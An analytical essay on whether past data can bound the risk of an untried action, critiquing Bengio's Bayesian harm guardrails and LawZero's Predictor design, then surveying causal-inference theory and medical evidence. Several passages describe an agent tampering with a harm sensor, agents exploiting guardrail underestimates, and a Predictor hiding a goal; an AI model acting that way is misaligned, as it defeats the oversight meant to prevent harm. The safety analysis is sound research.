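The assumption that all hypotheses are distinct distributions therefore excludes the case of the two valves. S and R are the same distribution over observations under past conditions, so the model can contain at most one of them. Bengio and colleagues note that such a distribution yields forecasts only for combinations of situation and action that have some probability under it, and the double opening has none. Its forecast must come from another part of the hypothesis, which is where S and R differ.

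A modeller might include both anyway. If R has a prior of 5 percent, the guardrail still works. The product is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for R and about 0.001 for S, so the guardrail picks R and its bound is 0.9. But if R starts ten bits behind S, as it did under the prior that favours short descriptions, R's product is about 0.0009, slightly less than S's 0.001. The guardrail then picks S and puts the risk at 0.1 percent. If R is true, that figure is too low by a factor of 900, and no number of single openings will correct it.

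A check of fit can reveal that the true hypothesis is missing from a model, but not always. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair but the only hypotheses with any prior probability are two opposite biases, say 70 percent heads and 30 percent heads. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other. A check of fit would reveal the problem, because 1,000 tosses would produce about 500 heads and neither hypothesis predicts that. But when R is true and missing from the plant's model, the posterior settles on S, which fits the data perfectly even though its forecast of harm is wrong.

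### Data that change as the agent acts

An agent that learns changes its behaviour, so its later records come from a different distribution than its earlier ones. The second result, Proposition 4.5 in the paper, allows for this. It also doesn't assume that hypotheses are distinct, which makes it more useful than the first for the valves.

The guardrail ranks the hypotheses from the most to the least probable, θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> and so on, and keeps a credible set. For a chosen number α between 0 and 1, the set contains θ<sub>n</sub> if

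p(θ<sub>n</sub> | y) ≥ α [p(θ<sub>1</sub> | y) + … + p(θ<sub>n</sub> | y)]

A hypothesis enters the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. When α is 1, only the top hypothesis qualifies. A smaller α admits more hypotheses, but always a finite number. The guardrail's estimate is the highest h(θ) among the hypotheses in the set.

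The guarantee also depends on δ, the chance of failure the designer will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's estimate for any action.

The proof shows that the data are unlikely ever to greatly lower the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. It uses the inverse posterior, which is one divided by that probability. Suppose the next record is a coin toss, and the probability of heads is 0.5 under the true hypothesis and 0.6 on average over all hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse posterior by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails. Heads and tails are equally likely because the true hypothesis generates the tosses, so the expected multiplier is 1. The same calculation works for any kind of record, so the inverse posterior never rises on average.

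By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. The reciprocal of the truth's posterior is such a quantity, so the posterior has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever falling below a tenth of its prior. More generally, the posterior stays above δ times the prior with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the true hypothesis stays in the set, because α is smaller than δ times the prior and the bracket in the definition never exceeds 1.

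Bengio and colleagues show that nobody can improve this guarantee in general. In their example, one possible first record is certain under the false hypothesis but has a probability of only δ under the true one. Both hypotheses treat every later record as a fair coin toss. If the misleading first record occurs, it multiplies the odds on the true hypothesis by δ, and no later record can restore them.

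### The guardrail at the valves

With S at 95 percent and R at 5 percent, S is always in the credible set. R is also in it if 0.05 ≥ α × (0.95 + 0.05), which means α is at most 0.05. In that case, the guardrail estimates the risk of opening both valves at 0.9 and blocks the action under any sensible threshold. With a larger α, R is excluded and the estimate is 0.001.

The theorem's condition is stricter. If R is true and the designer accepts a failure chance of 0.1, α must be below 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The extra factor of ten protects against records that happen to mislead. A log of single openings cannot mislead in this way because it does not change the odds between S and R, so any α up to 0.05 would work here.

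The condition is hard for a designer to apply because it depends on the prior of the true hypothesis, and nobody knows which hypothesis is true. If S is true, any α below 0.095 meets the condition. But a designer who was confident in S and chose 0.09 would exclude R. If R starts ten bits behind, α has to be below about 0.0001, and the set will then also include many other improbable hypotheses, some of which predict disaster from harmless actions.

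The table gives the estimated risk of opening both valves under several versions of the guardrail. The first row uses the ordinary average over the posterior.

| How the guardrail estimates harm | R at 5% | R ten bits behind S | R missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all hypotheses | 4.6% | 0.19% | 0.1% |
| Most plausible pessimist (fixed source) | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest forecast in the credible set, α = 0.004 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
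| Highest forecast in the credible set, α = 0.00009 | 90% | 90% | 0.1% |

The last column is the same in every row because, if the sampler never produces R, the credible set contains only S for every value of α. The estimate is then 0.001 and the action passes, however cautious the guardrail is about the hypotheses it has.

Even a sampler that can produce R may not produce it in time. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and the valve example illustrates one possible reason. A hypothesis with a posterior of half a percent can add at most half a percentage point to an average, so missing it barely changes the average. But the same hypothesis can raise the maximum from 0.1 percent to 90 percent. A perfect sampler needs about 600 draws to have a 95 percent chance of producing it, and about 3,000 draws for a rival ten bits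 behind. More draws don't help if the sampler is missing the mode that contains the hypothesis.

The paper lists two relevant open problems. The first is that an agent may learn to propose actions that exploit errors in the estimated risk, and a missing rival produces such an error. An agent that looks for the most rewarding action the guardrail will allow could therefore find actions whose danger is underestimated more often than chance would suggest. The second is that a complete theory of the world is too large to compute with. Bengio and colleagues suggest bounds that need only partial explanations, like those people use when they consider what could go wrong before doing something risky. For the plant, "the two flows might react" would be enough. Such bounds might remove the need for a single hypothesis that is right about everything, although the system would still have to come up with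 the partial explanation.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

The paper gives its own example of two hypotheses that past data cannot separate. Under the first, the variable the guardrail predicts equals 1 when harm has occurred. Under the second, it equals 1 when somebody or something has recorded that harm occurred. The hypotheses otherwise make the same predictions.

As long as the recording works, each record is equally probable under both hypotheses, so their relative odds stay at the prior odds. If the recording ever fails to log a harm, the evidence favours the second hypothesis, which is wrong, because it correctly predicts what the recording process produces, while the first predicts an entry that never appears. Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect the intended meaning to prevail, even if every record so far has been accurate.

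Suppose a sensor in the plant logs bursts, and an agent proposes to cut the sensor's wire. Under the second hypothesis, this is an excellent safety measure because it reduces the number of recorded bursts to zero. Under the first hypothesis, cutting the wire prevents no bursts, and if that hypothesis also counts tampering as harm, it assigns the action a high probability of harm.

The credible set helps here because, with a small enough α, it very probably contains both hypotheses until the recording first fails. The guardrail could then block the first act of tampering because the act is harmful under one of them. This is the best case for the method, since it protects against a mistake that no amount of past data could have corrected. It also requires that the designers or the sampler have included the intended meaning of harm in the model.

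### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and each reward varies around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates those probabilities after every reward. It tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.

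If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. This is meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds. One used the bound for data from a fixed source, one used the credible set, one used the ordinary posterior average, and one, a "cheating" guardrail, used the true risk.

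| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True risk ("cheating") | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No explosions at low thresholds; frequent explosions at higher ones, with generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Rarely rejected an arm; frequent explosions |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Rejected almost everything; few explosions and little reward |
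| Bound for a fixed source | About as cautious as the credible set with a low α |

Even the cheating guardrail fails at a threshold of 0.1 because small risks add up over many actions. If every action had a 10 percent chance of an explosion, 25 actions would cause at least one explosion about 93 percent of the time. With a middling α, the credible set did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. So the experiment does not show a clear practical advantage for the credible set, the more elaborate method.

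In a separate run, the credible set's estimate was usually at least as high as the true risk, and for larger values of α this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. With a large α, the guardrail also usually underestimated the danger where it mattered, on arms that had a 50 percent chance of exploding. The overall rate stayed high because the guardrail overestimated the risk of safer arms.

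The true list was always among the agent's 1,024 hypotheses, with the same prior as the others. The experiment therefore tested how much caution to apply to hypotheses the agent already has, and did not test the effect of a missing one. Untried actions were also easier to judge because every arm draws on the same hidden list, so a reward from one arm is evidence about the others. A rival like R would need two features that are harmless separately and explosive together. None of the hypotheses allows for that, and the simulated machine never behaved that way.

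### What LawZero's later design assumes

LawZero, a research organisation where Bengio works, has since made a much broader safety case for this kind of guardrail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, the Predictor, that would learn to approximate the posterior probability of any statement in natural language. The Predictor can answer a question directly or average over a few explanatory statements that a second network, the Explainer, proposes. The guardrail uses the Predictor to calculate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold.

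This guardrail averages over the posterior instead of taking the maximum over a credible set. Suppose an operator asks for advice and will open one valve, as usual, if none comes. Advice to open both valves raises the log-odds of a burst by 3.9 if R has a posterior of 5 percent, and by 0.6 if R is ten bits behind S. If R is missing, the increase is zero, so the guardrail allows the advice at any threshold above zero.

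The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that misjudges harm in a way that serves some hidden goal. The paper argues that a difficult harm requires many coordinated underestimates, which few Predictors make and nothing in the training rewards. In its example of a mental-health chatbot, 10,000 independent errors with a 1 percent chance each would all occur with a probability of 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. According to the paper, the theorem does not assume this independence. Relying on it would be a mistake, because a Predictor with no hypothesis under which flattery harms a certain kind of patient could make all 10,000 errors for one reason.

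The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or the failure at the valves. That failure also falls outside the definition of a dangerous Predictor, which measures the risk of deployment by the posterior's own forecast. If the posterior gives almost no weight to R, a Predictor that approves the double opening counts as safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". They assume that a system guided by the exact posterior would be safe enough, and say that designers must check or assume this for each kind of harm.

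Three of their requirements would have to close that gap. Requirement 3.11 states that the model class contains at least one correct causal model, and that every causal model in the class has a prior above zero. They defend this on the grounds that the models are written in a language general enough to express every known scientific model, since it includes natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. That is a good answer to the worry that the language cannot express R, which takes only one sentence, but a weaker answer to the worry about the sampler. Nobody can compute the exact posterior, and the Explainer proposes only a small set of statements for each question, so a hypothesis can have the right probability in the exact posterior and still never come up in practice.

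Requirement 3.16 is that the data be informative, meaning that as the data set grows, it must come to reveal as much about the true causal model as all observable facts together would. It is meant to ensure that data collection uncovers enough about the world in the long run. But a fact counts as directly observable only if it has some chance of entering the data. If nobody ever opens both valves, the result of doing so is not directly observable, and nobody can deduce it from the facts that are. A log of single openings can then fully satisfy the requirement without distinguishing S from R.

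If double openings do have some chance of entering the data, the requirement guarantees that the data will eventually settle the matter, but this may happen after the accident. Until then, the requirement is also insensitive to improbable rivals, because it measures information as an average over the prior. When R is ten bits behind S, learning which one is true provides only about 0.011 bits on average.

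### Does a shared mechanism settle an untried combination?

Requirement 3.32 comes closest to connecting past data to a new action. It requires every future variable to have a past variable with the identical causal mechanism. The authors justify this by saying that causal laws do not change with time. A pipe will obey the same physics tomorrow as it did yesterday, so what the Predictor has learned about the mechanism from the data still applies.

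The requirement rules out a hypothesis like grue, in which the rule changes on a certain date, as long as the date is not one of the mechanism's inputs. But it does not determine what the mechanism returns for inputs it has never received. The paper defines a mechanism as a function that takes the values of all of a variable's causes, plus random noise, and returns the variable's value. The mechanism for a burst pipe therefore covers every combination of valves, including those absent from the log.

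| Valves open | Openings in the log | Chance of a burst under S | Chance of a burst under R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 500 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B only | 500 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A and B | 0 | 0.1% | 90% |

S and R both meet the requirement because each column describes a single, unchanging mechanism that applies to past and future openings. The requirement guarantees that the last row will be the same tomorrow as it was yesterday, but it doesn't determine what that row contains. The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty valves have more than a million combinations, so a log of 1,000 openings covers fewer than one in a thousand.

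A defender of the requirement could reply that the table is too coarse. Suppose the valves affect the pipe only through its pressure. Opening both might raise the pressure to 40 bar, and engineers may have tested the same kind of pipe at 40 bar many times. Those tests would then predict the outcome, even though the valves have never been open together. Much successful engineering works this way, and a Predictor that has learned from the whole scientific literature could do it more widely than any single plant. But the reply holds only if the valves affect the pipe through pressure alone. If they carry chemicals that react with each other, the pressure tests don't settle what will happen, and nobody can tell whether the chemicals react from a log in which the valves were only opened one at a time.

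The authors make a similar point in Remark 4.15. They write that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some questions, much as new experiments in "previously untested regimes" can overturn an established scientific theory. They expect such questions to become rarer as training continues, and suggest extra caution where safety is at stake.

Rarity is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, it is relative to the questions that users typically ask, and questions about a novel action may be a tiny fraction of those. Second, the paper's formal measure of overconfidence compares the Predictor with the exact posterior, not with the world. For a given level ρ, the Predictor fails if it gives harm a probability below ρ/2 while the posterior gives it more than ρ. When R is ten bits behind S, the exact posterior puts the risk of the double opening at 0.19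 percent. A Predictor that has lost R puts it at 0.1 percent. No value of ρ makes that a failure, so the measure would count a Predictor without R as suitably cautious.

### Replies

The most direct criticism of the harm bound is a forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*. It accepts the theorems but argues that their central condition cannot be enforced independently. Verifying that the model contains a hypothesis that is correct in every detail relevant to harm would require verifying that the system understands the world well enough, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The note adds that if the condition fails, the bound provides no weaker guarantee.

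This is mostly right, but it overstates the case in two ways. First, engineers can sometimes detect an omission without solving the whole problem. For example, anyone who reads the plant's modelling language can see whether it allows valves to interact. Second, although the theorem requires the true hypothesis, the guardrail can succeed with any credible hypothesis that is at least as pessimistic as the truth about the proposed action, even if it is wrong about the reason. A crude rule that untried combinations usually burst pipes would have blocked the double opening. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a hypothesis will be present.

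An earlier forum post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that a system that never acts may be unable to understand the world, because learning about causes requires intervention. The objection is too strong as a general claim, since a Predictor can learn from records of other people's experiments. It is stronger for a novel action, because no such record exists.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models already obey the law of total probability, a property that LawZero's training is meant to produce. Under this law, a direct answer must equal the average over possible explanations, each weighted by its probability. If the direct answer were 4.6 percent and the average over the Explainer's proposals were 0.1 percent, the Explainer would probably have left something out. Agreement between the two would not show that the explanations are complete, because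 a Predictor that has learned only S gives 0.1 percent both ways.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) suggests replacing the single estimate of harm with a set of estimates. He mainly discusses forecasts that influence the events they predict, but notes that a guardrail could compare the highest estimate in the set with its threshold and then deploy, abstain or defer. In the valve example, the range from 0.1 to 90 percent would stop the action, but only if the model contains R. An analyst who assumes nothing about combinations absent from the log would get a range from 0 to 100 percent without having to think of R. But opening valve A alone on a public holiday may also be absent from the log, and it would get the same range. To treat the holiday as irrelevant and the second valve as relevant, the analyst needs assumptions about which causes can interact.

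## How often do past data leave the effect of a new action undecided in theory?

Every causal forecast needs some assumption of this kind. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that data from only observing a system never determine the effects of every possible intervention on it. A rival explanation therefore always exists for passive data, but it can be far-fetched or disagree about something harmless.

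### The causal hierarchy theorem

The proof concerns structural causal models, in which each variable has a function that computes it from its causes and from random hidden inputs. To represent an intervention, the modeller replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged.

Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions about a model into three levels, which they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first level covers observation, such as how often patients who take a drug recover. The second covers intervention, such as how many patients would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. A level collapses to the one below if the answers to the lower level's questions settle all the questions at the higher level. The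 causal hierarchy theorem shows that this almost never happens, in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse.

In the theorem, the word "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. For every model, there is another that gives the same probabilities for observations but a different probability for the result of some intervention.

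One of their examples uses only two hidden coin tosses. In model 1, a patient takes the drug if coin 1 is heads and recovers if coin 2 is heads, so the drug has no effect. In model 2, a patient takes the drug if the coins match, and recovers if coin 1 is heads, or if coin 2 is heads and the patient has taken the drug.

| Coins 1 and 2 | Model 1, as observed | Model 2, as observed | Model 1, drug for everyone | Model 2, drug for everyone |
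|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, tails | No drug, no recovery | Drug, no recovery | No recovery | No recovery |
| Tails, heads | No drug, recovery | No drug, no recovery | Recovery | Recovery |
| Heads, tails | Drug, no recovery | No drug, recovery | No recovery | Recovery |
| Heads, heads | Drug, recovery | Drug, recovery | Recovery | Recovery |

Under both models, each of the four combinations of drug and recovery has a probability of 1/4, so the drug appears to have no effect. But if everyone took it, half of the patients would recover under model 1 and three quarters under model 2. The last clause of model 2 resembles R's clause about the two valves. It applies only to patients who take the drug although their coins differ, and no patient does that until somebody intervenes. If we replace "recovery" with "death", the same records are compatible with a drug that raises the death rate from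 50 to 75 percent.

### Which steps the theorems cover

Some statisticians object that "probability zero" depends on how one measures a set of models. Ibeling and Icard (2021) therefore proved a topological version in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They show that collapse can happen only in a meagre set, which is a countable union of sets that each leave an open gap inside every open region. Their main theorem covers only the step from interventions to counterfactuals.

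| Step | When the lower level settles the higher, in Bareinboim and colleagues | The same, in Ibeling and Icard |
|---|---|---|
| Observations to interventions | Never | Never |
| Interventions to counterfactuals | Only in a set of measure zero | Only in a meagre set |

Suppose that in a trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may affect nobody, or it may save 10 percent of patients and kill another 10 percent. Ibeling and Icard construct a pair of models that differ in this way but predict the same results for every possible experiment. The difference doesn't matter for a guardrail that forecasts the overall death rate, but it does for one that counts each death caused by the drug as a harm.

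The valve log already records interventions but leaves open the result of a different one, so it fits neither row of the table exactly. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (2020) considers a similar case, in which a biologist can disturb only one gene at a time but wants to know the effect of disturbing several together. Even with passive data added, single-gene experiments do not identify the joint effect unless the biologist restricts the form of the equations. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) count the rules that fit the data in a simple setting where each combination of causes has a definite yes-or-no result. Each combination that never occurs in the data doubles the number of rules that fit.

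### Why data cannot confirm the missing assumption

Researchers get around these results by making assumptions about the model, such as that there are no unmeasured confounders. Ibeling and Icard examine whether statistics could ever confirm such an assumption. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests, on larger and larger samples, whose chance of accepting the hypothesis approaches 1 if it is true and stays below a fixed limit, such as 5 percent, if it is false.

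Suppose some assumption would let the hospital work out the effect of every intervention from its records, and model 1 satisfies it. Model 2 must then violate it, because the two models produce the same records but disagree about an effect. Any test of the records accepts the assumption equally often under both models, so the hospital cannot reliably check the assumption from its records. The same argument applies to any assumption this strong, because every model has a counterpart that produces the same records but disagrees about an effect.

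The hospital can tell the two models apart by giving the drug to randomly chosen patients, because about 50 percent of them will recover under model 1 and 75 percent under model 2. For the valves, though, the corresponding experiment is to open both. Experiments are not enough to settle counterfactuals in general. Ibeling and Icard prove that nobody can verify an assumption that would settle them, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment.

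An assumption may be reasonable even if nobody can verify it from the data. Data can refute some such assumptions, and people can have good grounds for others. For example, a hospital that assigned the drug by lottery knows that no hidden illness influenced who got it, because it knows how the lottery worked.

### How many causal graphs fit the same data

Counting causal graphs can show how common rival explanations are, beyond showing that they exist. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Observational data show which variables are independent of one another, sometimes only after adjusting for others, but different graphs can imply the same independences. For example, in A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, the only independence implied is that A and C are independent once B is known. A → B ← C implies a pattern that no other graph shares. The 25 possible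 graphs of three variables without loops fall into 11 classes, with an average of about 2.3 graphs per class, where all graphs in a class imply the same independences.

Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables. With ten variables there are about 10<sup>18</sup> classes, with an average of 3.73 graphs each, and the average had almost stopped growing. About 27 percent of the classes contain a single graph. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, proved that the average approaches a finite limit as the number of variables grows. They quote a simulated value of 3.94 for the limit, but Gillispie and Perlman's exact counts are more consistent with about 3.75.

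These averages make a researcher's position look slightly better than it is, because a graph chosen at random is more likely to come from a large class. With three variables, the average class has 2.3 members, but the class of a randomly chosen graph has about 3.2 on average. With ten variables, only about 7 percent of graphs are alone in their class. Still, Schmid and Sly proved that the average class size for a randomly chosen graph also stays bounded as the number of variables grows.

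The numbers stay small only under particular assumptions. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, list three: no feedback loops, no hidden common causes, and equal probability for every graph. The last assumption puts nearly all the probability on dense graphs, in which about half of all pairs of variables have an arrow between them. They expect useful real-world graphs to be much sparser.

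In a sparse graph, many variables have just one cause, which has no cause of its own in the graph. Reversing the arrow between such a variable and its cause does not change any independence. If a graph has twenty separate pairs like this, each arrow can point either way, so at least 2<sup>20</sup> graphs, or about a million, fit the same data. Jahn and colleagues prove that if variables have a fixed average number of neighbours, the expected number of graphs that fit the same data grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. If graphs can contain loops or hidden common causes, this number grows at least exponentially, even when all graphs are equally probable.

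Counting graphs does not reveal the problem with the valves, because S and R can share one graph, with an arrow from each valve to the pipe, and differ only in the rule that determines when the pipe bursts. *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects* (2012) restates a well-known result that observational data identify every causal effect if the graph is known and every variable is measured. But the calculation uses the outcomes of past cases in which the causes had the values in question, and the log has no cases in which both valves were open.

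### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski developed a more direct measure of what the data leave undecided. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the general procedure. Analysts first find every value of the unknown quantity that is compatible with the data, assuming little more than that the records are a fair sample. They then add assumptions and report how much each one narrows the range.

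In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give a drug to 29 percent of patients. Of all patients, 21.5 percent take the drug and survive, and 22.7 percent survive without taking it. The survival rate is therefore 74 percent among treated patients and 32 percent among untreated ones, so the drug looks excellent.

To bound the survival rate if everyone took the drug, the analyst treats the two groups separately. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out Manski's derivation, which starts from

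P(Y<sub>1</sub> = 1) = P(Y<sub>1</sub> = 1 | X = 1) P(X = 1) + P(Y<sub>1</sub> = 1 | X = 0) P(X = 0)

Here X is 1 for patients who took the drug, and Y<sub>1</sub> is 1 for patients who would survive with it. The records give every term except P(Y<sub>1</sub> = 1 | X = 0), the survival rate that untreated patients would have had with the drug. If that rate is 0, the survival rate with everyone taking the drug is 0.215, and if it is 1, the result is 0.215 + 0.71 = 0.925. The same steps give the range if no one took the drug.

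| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if everyone takes the drug | 21.5% | 92.5% | 25% |
| Survival if nobody takes it | 22.7% | 51.7% | 40% |
| Effect of the drug, in percentage points | −30.2 | +69.8 | −15 |

The true values come from the model behind the example. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and the doctors mostly gave it to resistant patients. Giving it to everyone would reduce survival from 40 to 25 percent.

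The range for each action is as wide as the share of patients who did not receive it, which is 71 percentage points for the drug and 29 for no drug. The range for the effect is therefore always 100 points wide, and it always includes zero. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that such bounds are often of little practical interest.

If nobody has ever taken an action, P(X = 1) is zero, so the term estimated from the data disappears and the range runs from 0 to 1. This is the case for the double opening, which the plant has never tried. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) derives the same kind of bound for decision rules that choose actions the old rule never took, then narrows it by assuming that outcomes vary smoothly. That assumption is reasonable for a slightly higher dose of a familiar drug but harder to defend for a second valve, since R predicts an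 abrupt change.

Other assumptions narrow the range for the valves by very different amounts. If the plant assumes that opening a second valve never makes the pipe safer, the chance of a burst is between 0.1 and 100 percent, a range too wide to help the operator. The plant could instead assume that the risks from the two valves add up, similar to the approach in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025). If the pipe never bursts with both valves closed, the chance is then exactly 0.2 percent, but the plant gets this precision by assuming that R is false.

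Manski and Nagin (1998), in *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects*, applied this approach to records of young offenders in Utah, some of whom judges had sent to residential treatment. They first calculated bounds on the treatment's effect on reoffending without assuming anything about how judges decide. They then tried two assumptions, that judges choose whichever sentence minimises reoffending and that judges send higher-risk offenders to residential treatment. The same records led to different conclusions about the treatment depending on the assumption.

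### Reasons for less alarm

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. The theorem guarantees a disagreement about some intervention, but sets no minimum size for it. If the extra clause in model 2 worked for only one eligible patient in a million, the two models would still count as different, even though they would forecast recovery rates of 50 percent and 50.000025 percent. The disagreement may also be unrelated to harm. Manski's bounds do measure the size of the disagreement, but they extend to the most extreme rival explanation and don't measure how plausible it is.

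For some kinds of model, past data determine the effect of a new action. Ibeling and Icard mention the best-known class, in which all relations are linear, the noise is not bell-shaped and there are no hidden common causes. In such models, the data show which variable causes the other. Suppose that X is +1 or −1 with equal probability and that Y = X + N, where N is independent noise that is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. Predicting Y from X leaves an error of N, which is independent of X. Predicting X from Y, the wrong direction, gives the estimate Y/2. The error is then 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The wrong model does not fit because its error should be independent of Y. With bell-shaped noise, the errors would be independent in both directions, so the data would not show which variable is the cause.

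*Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders* (2024) extends this work to models with hidden common causes. In a test on 500 random graphs per setting, the data identified every sampled effect when the analyst knew the graph. Without knowledge of the graph, the share of effects identified fell by an amount that depended on the graph's density and on how many of the variables were observed.

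These results are useful where linearity is credible. But a linear model of the valves has no interaction term, so choosing one rules out R before any data arrive. Molinari recalls that Koopmans and Reiersøl warned researchers in 1950 to resist choosing a model because it makes the quantity they care about identifiable.

Data can determine a model's predictions even when they leave most of its parameters very uncertain. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of biological systems. In all of them, behaviour depended strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on many others, a pattern they call sloppiness. Fitting such a model can produce tight predictions because the data fix the combinations that strongly affect its behaviour.

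Past data can settle the effect of one new action and leave the effect of another undecided. Suppose past measurements of two resistors in series give their total resistance, 10 ohms, but not how it divides between them. At 20 volts the current will be 2 amps however the resistance divides, even if nobody has applied 20 volts before. But if someone bypasses the first resistor, the current at 20 volts will be 4 amps if the two are equal and 20 amps if the first accounts for 9 of the 10 ohms. The same problem arises in D'Amour's hospital example. The hospital's records determine 4b + g, which is enough to forecast stays under the usual prescribing, but the effect of changing the doses depends on b alone.

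Knowledge of mechanisms rules out many more rivals. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that scientists who know how a system works, as they may in molecular biology or Newtonian physics, can calculate the effect of an intervention directly. A chemist who knows what the two valves carry may be able to dismiss or confirm R without opening either one. Engineers often forecast the results of untried combinations successfully in this way, which is good evidence that most of the rivals allowed by Manski's bounds can be ignored. But the knowledge has to include the mechanism that determines the result. Bravo's designers knew a great deal of physics, and the yield was still more than twice their prediction.

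### From existence to frequency

Data alone never rule out harm from an action without precedent, so ruling it out requires an assumption. How often that assumption is wrong depends on how often real systems contain interactions that past conditions never triggered, and how often people choose actions that trigger them. The theorems don't measure either frequency. They use distributions over models, and the counts treat graphs as equally probable, because this makes the mathematics tractable, but nobody has shown that real systems follow those distributions. Suppose a plant has 20 valves and its log contains only single openings. Every result above holds whether none of the 190 possible pairs would burst the pipe or all of them would. Estimating the proportion requires looking at what happened when people opened pairs of valves in similar plants.

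## How often have forecasts from past data failed once people acted?

In medicine, researchers often estimate a drug's effect from the records of patients who happened to take it, and others later measure the effect in a randomized trial, where chance rather than hidden illness decides who gets the drug. Comparing the two results gives a rough failure rate for forecasts from past data.

### Medical records against trials

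The broadest comparisons come from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. In 2014 Anglemyer and colleagues combined 14 earlier reviews. These covered 1,583 meta-analyses (each pooling several studies of one question) and 228 medical conditions, according to *Randomized controlled trials*, an article about evidence in vascular surgery. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results of trials and observational studies differed by 8 percent on average, with an uncertainty range that included no difference. In *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) updated the comparison with 47 reviews covering 2,869 trials and 3,924 observational studies, and could use 34 of the reviews in their main analysis. The average difference was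 again 8 percent, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 15 percent. The researchers had low confidence in this figure because many of the reviews had weak methods and the findings varied a good deal.

The average difference can be small even when many forecasts are bad. If one observational study doubles the true risk ratio and another halves it, the average is exactly right, though both studies are badly wrong. In the update by Toews and colleagues, 23 of the 34 reviews found that the two kinds of study agreed on average, so about a third did not. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* compares 54 pairs of studies and finds perfect agreement on average. But the two studies pointed in the same direction in only 32 of the pairs, and in 9 they differed by more than chance would explain. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals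 assessed in observational studies* finds no significant difference on average, but an "extreme" difference in 43.2 percent of comparisons. In 17.6 percent, the two estimates differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

Some of these disagreements arose because the two studies differed in what they measured, for instance the effect in older patients or at a different dose. The RCT-DUPLICATE team tried to avoid such differences by imitating 32 drug trials with American insurance claims, as Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) describe in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The team applied each trial's entry rules to the insured patients and matched people who started the drug with people who started the alternative on more than 100 characteristics. They published the plan for each study before looking at its outcomes.

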